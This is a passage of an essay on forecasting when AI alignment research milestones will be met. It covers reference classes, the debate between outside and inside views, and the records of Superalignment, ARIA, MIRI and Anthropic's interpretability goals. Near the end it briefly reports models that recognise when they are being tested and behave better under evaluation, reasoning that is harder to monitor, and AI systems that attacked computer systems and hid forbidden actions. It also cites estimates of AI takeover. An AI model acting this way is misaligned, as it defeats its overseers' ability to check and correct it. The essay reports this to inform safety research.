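Suppose a team wants to build the automated auditor mentioned earlier to find the behaviours hidden in the AuditBench models. Several past records seem relevant. The auditor is software, so the team could compare it with the IT projects, which suggest even odds of finishing on time. It is also a new technology that has only worked in a laboratory, and spacecraft that began with components at that stage took on average 78 percent longer than planned. Someone who doubts that anyone knows how to build it might treat it as an open problem, like a mathematical conjecture, and expect to wait decades.

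Philosophers call this difficulty the **reference class problem**. Any event belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate, and probability theory doesn't determine which one to use. John Venn described the problem in 1866. Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which is close to Flyvbjerg's advice.

That rule often gives no answer. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, repeat a puzzle about a rodeo where only ten of the 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent judged as a spectator, 10 percent as a former Scout and 33 percent as a Canadian. The narrowest class contains only Alfred, so it has no statistics, and neither of the next two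 is narrower than the other. (The totals do give Alfred away. Nine and two make eleven, only ten people paid, and so one payer was both a Scout and a Canadian. Real data are seldom so helpful.)

Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every serious account of probability faces the reference class problem, including accounts that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. In his view, a probability is always relative to some condition. The same project has one probability of finishing on time given that it is a software project and another given that it is a research project, and the forecaster still has to decide which to act on.

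The problem shrinks when there are many forecasts to check. Roth and Tolbert call a forecasting model consistent with a class *S* if

|average forecast in S − actual frequency in S| ≤ ε

where ε is the error they are willing to tolerate. Suppose two forecasters give the chance of on-time completion for 200 projects, and both are consistent with every class that anyone has thought to check. For 50 of the projects, however, one says 70 percent and the other says 30. Those 50 projects are a new class, which anyone can check. If 20 of them finish on time, the actual frequency is 40 percent, so the more optimistic forecaster is 30 points out and has to revise. Two good forecasters can't go on disagreeing about a large share of the cases, whichever classes they started with.

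Alignment research has too few finished milestones for a test like this, and many of them take years. A research group could build up the data by writing down a dated probability for every small result it expects. For a single large milestone, the choice of class remains a judgement, and a forecaster can at best state the reasons for it.

### Four kinds of milestone

Alignment research milestones fall roughly into four kinds, which should be compared with different past projects. Much of the disagreement about reference classes comes from treating the research as one kind of project.

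| Kind of milestone | Example | Closest past projects | What their record can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering deliverable | A system that screens the actions of a company's coding agents, by a set date | IT projects, and weapons or spacecraft built mostly from proven parts | A distribution of delays |
| Research tool with a measurable score | An auditor that identifies the hidden behaviour in 50 of the 56 AuditBench models | Projects of industrial laboratories, and spacecraft that started from laboratory technology | A wider distribution of delays, and some idea of how often projects fail |
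| Open theoretical problem | ARC's method for estimating network outputs, extended to trained networks | Mathematical conjectures | A yearly chance of a solution |
| Goal with no agreed test | Interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" | The war on cancer, the Fifth Generation project, the Human Brain Project | Little more than a warning that such programmes tend to miss their original goals |

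Of the four features that determine a milestone's reference class, the most important is whether the milestone has a clear definition of completion. Without one, nobody can calculate an overrun ratio, because the ratio depends on which result people agree to count as completion, as it did for the human genome. Anthropic's 2027 interpretability target also lacks a clear definition of completion.

Novelty widens the range of outcomes as well as raising the average, as it did for the cost of the weapons Marshall and Meckling studied. A system that uses existing models to screen coding agents is closer to a cargo plane with proven engines, while an auditor that has to find behaviour its designers never imagined is closer to the first guided missiles.

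A team that gets quick feedback can learn from its mistakes in days. Researchers can run a new auditor on the AuditBench models, look at the score and try again, much as the genome laboratories could improve their process with every batch. But nobody can fully test a method for controlling systems smarter than people until such systems exist, and in that respect such a method resembles ITER.

The last feature is whether someone outside the team sets the deadline. Weapons contractors usually let the schedule slip to protect performance. An alignment team whose tool must be ready for a new model's release may not have that choice, since the company may release the model anyway. The team is more likely to deliver a less capable tool on time. Measuring delays would miss this shortfall, so a forecaster would learn more from how much of the promised performance past teams had reached by their deadlines.

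A milestone's reference class can change when researchers define the milestone more precisely. If somebody turned ARC's anomaly detection goal into a precise conjecture, it would become an open theoretical problem. Benchmarks such as AuditBench similarly turn parts of interpretability into measurable targets. But the new milestone may be much easier than the original goal, and a team can reach it without getting closer to that goal. An accurate forecast for the benchmark is then not very useful for predicting when the original goal will be reached.

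### The case for the outside view

The economist Robin Hanson made one of the earliest attempts to apply an outside view to AI. In *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008), he treats the arrival of advanced AI as one of a series of rare jumps to faster growth. He counts perhaps four so far: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago, and industry about 200 years ago. From these he predicts that the next jump would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to a month. Early adopters seem to have gained a smaller advantage with each jump, so he also doubts that a single AI in somebody's basement would take over the world.

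Hanson argues that people forget how quickly errors add up when they reason about details, and that they like inside views partly because they can show off what they know. He warns readers to expect excuses for why the next jump would be an exception.

The best evidence for this attitude comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran between 2010 and 2020. One question was whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range between June and September 2019. One forecaster speculated about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017.

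Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, tested whether forecasters who use comparison classes are more accurate. They trained a program to estimate, from the wording, how likely an explanation was to contain a comparison class, then compared the average for each forecaster's explanations with that person's accuracy. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 paid online workers. It was 0.32 in 1,948 yearly records from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments. No other feature of the writing that they measured had a higher correlation in those records. The two correlations account for about 3 and 10 percent of the differences in accuracy between people.

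A correlation might only mean that good forecasters happen to think in base rates, but the Good Judgment Project also ran an experiment. It randomly assigned some forecasters to a course of less than an hour whose first piece of advice was to look for comparison classes. Trained forecasters scored 6 to 12 percent better than untrained ones in each of the four years. The course taught several other principles, so we can't credit comparison classes with all of the improvement.

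It is less clear how far this carries over to alignment research. The questions stayed open for between several weeks and about a year, and in the 2019 tournament 70 percent of them concerned politics and international relations and only 4 percent concerned technology. Wars, elections and missile launches also have long records of past cases. Karvetski and colleagues say that a shrewd insight into an unusual case will sometimes give a better forecast than a crude reference class of dissimilar cases.

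According to *The outside view*, a chapter in Jason Collins's online notes on corporate decisions, Lovallo and colleagues found in 2012 that taking an outside view of private equity investments did better than relying on a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. This matters here because debates about alignment rely heavily on a few familiar analogies, such as the Manhattan Project.

Hanson's own forecast of AI progress shows how an outside view can go wrong. For several years he asked AI researchers he met how far their subfield had come toward human-level ability in the past 20 years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 percent. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. *AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson, 2012) concluded that there was probably at least a century to go, and perhaps many centuries. Fourteen years later, AI systems are solving mathematical conjectures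 that human experts had failed to resolve for decades, so the estimate was far too long.

The calculation assumed that the pace would stay constant. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports that Hanson questioned roughly 15 experts. Of the nine whose views on the pace were recorded, four said that progress was speeding up, three that it was steady and two that it was slowing down. The answers also depended on whom he asked, since the same extrapolation from a larger and more systematic survey gives about 36 years.

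### Draws from the same barrel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, accepts the evidence on the planning fallacy but denies that it supports forecasts like Hanson's. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010), he imagines a student who plans to hand in an assignment eight days before the deadline. The student planned to hand in the last three assignments ten, nine and ten days early, but handed them in one, one and two days early. The sensible forecast is one day early, and there is little point in listening to the student's reasons why this time will be different.

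Yudkowsky says past assignments help predict how long a new one will take because the new assignment is as similar to the past ones as they are to each other, has roughly the same causes, and was selected in the same way. He thinks none of these conditions holds for the origin of animal brains, the invention of farming and the arrival of self-improving AI. The homework experiments therefore can't show that Hanson's four jumps are the right evidence, or that people should stop considering anything else.

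Yudkowsky complained about what he called "reference class tennis", in which each player can pick a class that leads to the conclusion he already holds. A commenter named taw had classed the belief in a coming intelligence explosion with beliefs in a new world, good or evil, which taw said had never come true. Hanson put it in the class of growth jumps. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, which suggest that anyone predicting more of the same will look absurdly conservative. He thinks that calling the result an outside view hides the reasoning, possibly bad, behind the choice of class. He preferred to reason about causes and accept that his predictions would be weak and vague.

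Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and wasn't trying to end the discussion. He sees the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum, and says what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. Outside views mostly use surface features that people know to be useful, while inside views use more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky answered that the better test is to list the underlying events without labels and ask how much they reveal about the future event.

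Past projects are a useful reference class for some alignment milestones but not others. A team that has delivered five evaluation suites can use them to forecast how long a sixth will take, provided it kept a record of its original planned dates. A first attempt to supervise systems smarter than the supervisors has no comparable set of past projects, and the history of the war on cancer or of fusion research would be of little help in predicting when it will succeed.

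Yudkowsky may overestimate how well the outside view works even for homework. The tutorial study by Buehler and colleagues suggests that even when the tasks are all of the same kind, the outside view mainly removes a bias the forecasts share and does little to improve any single forecast.

His objection also doesn't make the researchers' own schedules reliable. *The Outside View isn't magic*, an essay on the same forum, attributes the planning fallacy to gaps in planners' models and to systematic optimism. The gaps tend to shrink as people meet the same situation repeatedly, but the optimism remains. Alignment researchers are in a new situation, so they probably have both problems. Someone who rejects every proposed class of past projects as a guide to how long the work should take can still expect the planners to be too optimistic.

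### What people mean by an outside view

Part of the argument is about what "outside view" means. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the term originally meant reference class forecasting but had come to cover many other practices, including extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses of the term involved a reference class.

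Kokotajlo worries that these habits gain credibility from experiments that never tested them. For example, Hanson called his estimate of a century an outside view, but it extrapolates a trend from expert opinions and contains no finished cases. Another of Kokotajlo's examples resembles how many people estimate research schedules. Someone feels that things take longer than expected, doubles the estimate, and admits that they should look for data. Doubling may be reasonable, but the number comes from intuition.

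Kokotajlo still likes reference classes, but he recommends naming the specific method instead of saying "outside view" or "inside view". He also sets a higher standard for a reference class than for an analogy, which can have fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, the five large programmes described earlier, from the Human Genome Project to the Human Brain Project, are analogies. Five is also too few to meet Flyvbjerg and Budzier's rule of thumb of using 20 to 30 past projects.

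A reviewer on the forum objected that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and that this is no reason to give those words up. The reviewer thought the broad distinction between inside and outside views is real and helpful, and that Kokotajlo should only have asked people to say more precisely what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept using both terms to separate reasoning about patterns from reasoning about mechanisms, without implying that either is more scientific.

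The milder version seems right, at least when forecasters use the method the label names. Others can check a claim like "Software projects of this size at this company took 1.5 times as long as planned, based on 30 cases", but they can't check "On the outside view, it will take longer".

### Several classes side by side

A forecaster who can't justify a single class can report several. Freitas-Groff (2023) did this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* to forecast an outcome, the chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction or take control of the resources people now control. He collected statistics for six classes and gave reasons for and against using each. Five of them give an estimate of the chance of extinction over 50 years. The average in the table weights the measures within a class by how credible he finds them.

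| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct by a newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

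The remaining class, governments and corporations, provides an estimate only for the share of resources controlled, which averages 20 percent. His estimate of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how he combines the classes. He estimates that AI would control between 5 and 60 percent of humanity's resources.

Some of these figures depend heavily on choices that the data can't settle. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the simple frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff starts instead from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard assumption for a rate about which one knows almost nothing, and updates it. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the expected chance for the next one is

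0.5 / (n + 1)

which is about 4.5 percent if ten past inventions count as threatening and 0.5 percent if a hundred do. Whoever decides which inventions seemed threatening at the time therefore decides most of the answer.

Freitas-Groff replies to both of Yudkowsky's complaints. He says a base rate should be a starting point that people then adjust. He also says reference class tennis is still informative, because some classes are more plausible than others and because it shows which class a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. According to his table, someone who is very worried about AI is probably thinking of what humans did to other animals, while someone who isn't worried is probably thinking of asteroids.

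The wide range makes his result hard to act on, but the format would suit research timelines well. A forecast for ARC's problem with trained networks could list the dates implied by the conjectures, by ARC's own earlier results and by industrial research projects, with a sentence on why each might mislead. Readers who disagreed with the final date could then see whether they disputed the evidence or the choice of reference class.

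### How hard people think the problem is

People who disagree about which reference class to use usually disagree about how difficult alignment is. *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in 2023, describes three scenarios without committing to any. In the optimistic one, existing techniques, such as training a model on human feedback, are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, avoiding catastrophe takes a major scientific and engineering effort that could succeed. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, so developers should not build one.

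The right comparison depends on which of these scenarios is true. In the optimistic scenario, most of the remaining work is engineering, so past software and well-understood hardware projects are a fair guide. Large research programmes and industrial laboratories are a better comparison for the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, there is no completion date to forecast, and the closest comparison is with problems that turned out to have no solution. The only useful number to estimate for this scenario is the probability that it is true.

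MIRI is close to the pessimistic end. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, compare aligning a superintelligence with launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers. They picked these fields because failures in them are hard to prevent. Engineers can't repair most probes after launch, a reactor can get out of control faster than its operators can react, and attackers need to find only one flaw. Yudkowsky uses the comparisons to explain how things could go wrong, not as a source of base rates, consistent with his earlier objections. If he and Soares are right that humanity gets only one try, how often such projects worked the first time would matter more than how late they ran.

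Statements from the past two years range between these positions. In his 2025 forecast, Amodei treats interpretability as a hard but ordinary research project. Christiano's 2026 odds for current approaches imply a large chance that any given agenda never reaches its goal. If Irving is right that researchers probably won't settle their main disagreements in time, it will still be hard to say which reference class applies.

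There is a risk of circular reasoning here. An optimist chooses software projects, gets a short forecast and feels confirmed, while a pessimist does the same with conjectures. One way to avoid this is to give each class a weight that reflects how likely it is to be the right one. The chance of reaching the milestone by time *t* is then

P(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …

where the weights *w* add up to 1 and each *F(t)* is the share of projects in that class, including abandoned ones, that had succeeded by time *t*.

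The weights on the reference classes should change as time passes. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to an engineering class, in which 80 percent of projects finish within three years, and to the conjectures, of which about 2 percent are solved in that time. If three years pass without a result, the weight on the engineering class should fall from 50 percent to about 17 percent, because the chance of no result by then was 20 percent for that class and 98 percent for the conjectures. A missed date is therefore evidence about how hard the problem is as well as how optimistic the planners were, but only if the forecaster wrote down the classes and weights beforehand.

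## What happened to alignment programmes that set themselves dates?

Three well-known alignment programmes published a date for reaching their goals: OpenAI's Superalignment team, the British government's Safeguarded AI programme and Anthropic's interpretability research. MIRI's 2017 research push had no published date, but its leaders abandoned it partly because it was too slow. The table shows where the four stood in early December 2026.

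| Programme | Goal | Date | Resources | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment (OpenAI), from July 2023 | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2027 | A promised 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023, and about 25 people at the end | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA), from mid-2024 | AI with mathematical guarantees of safety in critical fields such as power grids | End of 2027 | £59 million, including £18 million for machine learning | ARIA cancelled the machine learning part in 2025 and changed the aims of the rest |
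| New research directions (MIRI), from 2017 | New foundations for building AI that people can align | None published | Part of MIRI's budget, which was about $7.4 million in 2020 | MIRI's leaders stopped focusing on it in 2020 |
| Interpretability (Anthropic), goal announced April 2025 | Reliably detect most model problems | 2027 | Amodei gave no figures | Part of Anthropic's safety assessments, but the team has changed its priorities |

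### Superalignment and the missing computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI created the team because existing alignment methods, such as training on human feedback, rely on people to supervise a model, and it believed people wouldn't be able to supervise systems much smarter than they are.

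The team hoped to automate most of the work by building an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then using vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To align that first system, the team needed a way to train it on tasks that people can't easily grade. The team also had to search the system's behaviour and internals for problems, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods detected the misalignment.

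According to a footnote, solving the problem included "providing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". Few programmes define success in even that much detail, but researchers who disagree about how hard alignment is would probably also disagree about whether somebody had solved it.

OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success was not guaranteed, but gave no probability. It was optimistic because some ideas had shown promise in early experiments, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. These are all inside-view reasons, and OpenAI did not mention in its announcement how long comparable research had taken.

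The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

By then OpenAI had already failed to deliver the computing power it promised, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI reassessed the team's much smaller budget every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said that OpenAI had never clearly defined the 20 percent, which could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

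Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, who soon returned as chief executive, but another said the team had struggled from the start.

The team published experiments in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage of computing power held up the team's more ambitious ideas. The programme ended because of a dispute over resources and the departure of its leaders, so its end is little evidence of whether four years would have been enough. A forecaster who had studied only the technical plan would have missed this risk, but an outside view could have included it, since the industrial laboratories that Meadows and Marquis studied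 also closed projects for non-technical reasons.

OpenAI did not stop working on alignment. Altman and president Greg Brockman said the company would put more emphasis on testing models under development. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for outside researchers. OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which resembles the tool that Superalignment planned to build. But this target concerns AI research in general, and reaching it would not show that anyone can align a superintelligence.

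### Safeguarded AI and progress that came too fast

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds ambitious, risky research. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to contain a powerful AI system and use it to produce narrower systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would persuade other countries to deploy powerful AI only through such a "gatekeeper".

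The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA's call for proposals for the machine learning part, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered one £18 million grant to a non-profit organisation. Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and the winner would work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

ARIA halted the selection around that deadline and never awarded the grant. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained why in a November 2025 interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Every leading model of the past 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, showed the same pattern. He now expected many of the capabilities the grant would fund to appear soon without ARIA's help. When he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants,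 the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

ARIA's mistake was in forecasting how fast other people's work would go, the reverse of an ordinary overrun, and its own work had not started. The agency had considered this possibility and asked applicants to predict how their measures of progress would change over two years, both through their own research and through general improvements in AI. Within a few months, Dalrymple expected the general improvements to be large enough that the grant was no longer worth making.

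The cancellation also disrupted the rest of the plan. The machine learning team was due to approve the requirements for the software tools in May 2026 and take over their maintenance in autumn 2027, and neither milestone made sense without that team. A forecast for one part of a programme can therefore fail because of a decision about another part.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now aims to help AI systems carry out formal verification (proving mathematically that software or hardware meets a specification) on a much larger scale, starting with cybersecurity. On its programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA adds that it dropped a planned funding round for physical applications after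 rapid progress disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

AI progress undermined the programme in two ways. If general models acquire the skills ARIA wanted to pay for, the original goal gets closer without the grant. But if dangerous models are openly available, even a gatekeeper that works perfectly protects people much less.

Dalrymple's reason for cancelling is plausible, but it covers only part of what the £18 million would have bought. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit, a job that would take human engineers two to 17 weeks, but she also argues that the ability to check such software has not kept pace. ARIA also wanted the winner to set new standards of governance and security for an AI developer, which better models don't provide. Outsiders can't tell how much the quality of the applications influenced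 the decision.

ARIA is unusually willing to stop projects. Its *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that programme directors usually serve three years, which forces them to cut projects that aren't working. Dalrymple himself handed over to Ammann in 2026. Such an agency's cancellation rate would be a poor guide to a company or university that rarely closes anything.

### MIRI's push of 2017

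MIRI (2017) announced it would explore new research directions alongside its existing theoretical work. It wanted to find new low-level foundations for optimisation, the search for good solutions, and ways to build understandable parts of a mind. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, later described his favourite part of this work as an attempt to build AI on foundations that did not depend on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks.

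In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed, in the sense that neither Eliezer [Yudkowsky] nor I have sufficient hope" to keep focusing their main efforts on it. This wording is narrower than a plain statement of failure. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory, and some staff kept trying to rescue the work, while others left or moved to different experiments. MIRI quoted Soares's assessment again in its next strategy update, in 2024.

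Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. If the cause was execution, another team might succeed with the same project. If it was the difficulty of the subject, similar projects will probably also take a long time. If the theory is wrong, extra time would not help.

Outsiders can't easily judge which cause is most likely, because MIRI kept most of the work private. If Soares had said nothing, there would be hardly any public record that the project failed. A collection of published research would omit the whole effort, which is a severe form of survivorship bias.

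MIRI set no date for its research, but Soares said that part of the reason for losing hope was that the work was moving too slowly, given how soon he thought artificial general intelligence might arrive. He thought the researchers would do better to give up and try something with a real chance of being ready in time. A project judged this way can be too slow without missing a date, and the judgment depends on a forecast of AI progress as well as on the research.

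MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) says that the research had made less concrete progress than expected. MIRI did not publish what it had expected, so outsiders cannot tell how far the research fell behind. It did publish a forecast of its 2020 spending, with a range of $6.4 million to $7.4 million and a best guess of $6.8 million. Actual spending was slightly above the top of the range, largely because of the pandemic.

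### Interpretability by 2027

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei gave both Anthropic's 2027 goal and his own bet that interpretability would mature within five to ten years. He compared the mature method to a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in start-ups, and he urged other companies to do more, arguing that the goal was more likely to be met if the whole field worked on it.

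Amodei drew his confidence from recent progress. Researchers at Anthropic had learned to find features, combinations of a model's internal units that correspond to concepts people can recognise. They had found more than 30 million in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. In an early exercise, one group hid a flaw in a model and several other groups found it, some with interpretability tools.

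His date seems to be based on when people would need the method. In the same essay he wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. OpenAI likewise warned that superintelligence could arrive within the decade when it announced its four-year goal. A date chosen this way is weak evidence of how long the research will take.

By late 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability much more, but with different aims. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), part of a published list of dated safety goals, reports that interpretability had become an important part of how the company assesses its models' alignment. On 3 December Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that the company's interpretability team had changed course over the past year. The team had long tried to understand neural networks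 completely by breaking them into interpretable parts, but was now putting more effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and into new ways of describing how models think.

Lindsey's reasons concern the models themselves. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its text reveals less about what it is doing. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and companies need to find out why. Faster AI progress thus made interpretability more urgent and left researchers less time for the ambitious version.

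Interpretability tools are still improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version of a technique that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original averaged measurements from many positions in text, some of which were very noisy. The new version groups similar positions and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In tests it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat this result as preliminary, and revealing some steps more reliably is still far from detecting most problems.

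Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, says that the company's interpretability team had changed direction a year earlier, giving up its focus on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Team members were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including their own, and found that most existing techniques struggled with large models acting in complex environments. They now start from a safety problem, choose a test that today's models make possible, and try the simplest methods first. They did not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could be achieved with more time and investment.

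The team's work on sparse autoencoders shows how hard it was to tell whether the research was on track. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. For much of 2024 the researchers measured progress by how closely they could reconstruct the original activity from a small number of features. The score improved, but they couldn't say what level would be good enough or what it implied for using the method. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected a classifier built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. They concluded that the technique was useful for discovering unexpected things in a model, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was spending on it.

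Progress in the genome project was easier to interpret because the cost per letter largely determined how much of the genome a given budget could cover. Reconstruction scores had no such connection to finding a dangerous model, so extrapolating their improvement would have produced a precise date for reaching a given score, not for being able to find such a model.

Simple methods have sometimes worked surprisingly well. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When Lindsey's team identified a pattern in the model's activity linked to that recognition and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. The best version of the pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. The result shows that interpretability can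 already detect problems that ordinary tests miss, without anyone understanding the whole model. The leader of the DeepMind team discussed this example in a talk about the change of approach, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025).

Whether Anthropic will meet its goal depends partly on what "by 2027" means. In early December 2026, the team had less than a month left if it means before the year begins, and about 13 months if it means by the end of the year. Judging whether a method detects most problems also requires knowing how many problems there are. Researchers know this when they plant the problems themselves, as in AuditBench, but not for a model in ordinary use. Anthropic could therefore score highly on planted problems without showing that its method detects most problems in ordinary use. It is too early to judge Amodei's bet on a mature method by 2030 to 2035.

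### Late, cancelled, redefined and overtaken

Programmes can fail to meet a date in at least four ways, and an overrun ratio describes only the first.

| Outcome | What happens | Example | What an overrun ratio shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | The team keeps the goal and takes longer | The ITER fusion reactor | How much longer the work took |
| Cancelled | The team or its sponsor stops before reaching the goal | Superalignment, and most of MIRI's push | Nothing, because no completion date exists |
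| Redefined | The team continues with a different goal | The rest of Safeguarded AI, and DeepMind's interpretability research | A different figure for each goal |
| Overtaken | Outside events remove the reason for the work | The machine learning part of Safeguarded AI | Nothing, because other people's progress made the difference |

None of the four programmes was late by early December 2026, because all three published dates were still ahead. A forecaster who collected only missed deadlines would have found no problems with them. Treating a programme as complete when it ended would be even more misleading here than for the Fifth Generation project, because Superalignment would then have an overrun ratio of about 0.2 (ten of its planned 48 months).

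The categories overlap. Anthropic's interpretability research counts as partly redefined because the team moved away from trying to understand models completely. But the company's stated goal for 2027 was to detect problems, and the newer priorities may bring the team closer to it. ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of its programme because events had made it outdated. In such cases, a forecaster can learn more from the reason for the outcome than from its label.

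MIRI's leaders cancelled their programme largely because progress was slow, which is evidence that similar work takes a long time. Superalignment ended for reasons mostly unrelated to how hard its research was, so a forecaster could reasonably treat it like a young conjecture that is still open after ten months. A statistical method that treats both cancellations alike would be wrong about at least one of them. ARIA's decision is stronger evidence about the pace of AI than about the work it cancelled.

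Endings of this kind also distort the durations of the programmes that succeed. Suppose that each year a share *s* of the programmes still running reach their goal, and a share *e* end in some other way. Then

share that ever succeed = s / (s + e)

average duration of the successes = 1 / (s + e)

Suppose that each year 25 percent of the programmes still running succeed and another 25 percent end early. Half of all programmes then succeed, and those take two years on average. If no programme ended early, all of them would eventually succeed, but they would take four years on average. A record of successes alone therefore makes the work look twice as fast as it is, because the programmes that would have needed longest are the most likely to end before they succeed. This calculation assumes that both shares stay constant and that hard programmes are no more likely than easy ones to end early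 in a given year. MIRI's case suggests that the second assumption is too generous.

A forecaster also has to choose between predicting when a particular team will succeed and predicting when the result will exist. For the machine learning part of Safeguarded AI, the chance that ARIA's chosen team would deliver by the end of 2027 fell to zero, while Dalrymple came to expect the capability sooner. A company needs the first forecast to decide whether to fund a team, and the second to decide when it can safely use a method.

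### How much four cases can tell us

Like the large research programmes discussed earlier, these four are known for their promises or their endings, so they can't show how often alignment programmes meet their dates.

Four programmes would be too few to estimate the success rate well, even if they had been chosen at random. If programmes succeed with probability *p*, the chance that all four fail is (1 − p)⁴, which is 24 percent when *p* is 30 percent and about 6 percent when *p* is 50 percent. Four failures would therefore be compatible with almost any success rate up to about a half, and Anthropic's programme has not failed.

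The cases are not independent. Fast AI progress helped change both ARIA's programme and Anthropic's interpretability research, and MIRI's leaders judged their work against how soon they expected powerful AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used similar methods and learned from each other's results. If AI had progressed more slowly, the programmes might have run late more often and changed plans less often.

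Most of the explanations come from the people who made the decisions. ARIA, MIRI and Google DeepMind were unusually open about abandoning their earlier plans, but it is more comfortable to blame events than to admit a bad choice. Much of what outsiders know about the end of Superalignment comes instead from former employees and anonymous sources, who may have had grievances. Organisations that quietly drop a goal usually publish no explanation, so the reasons in these four cases may not be typical.

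## How do short-term safety goals and forecasts compare with the results?

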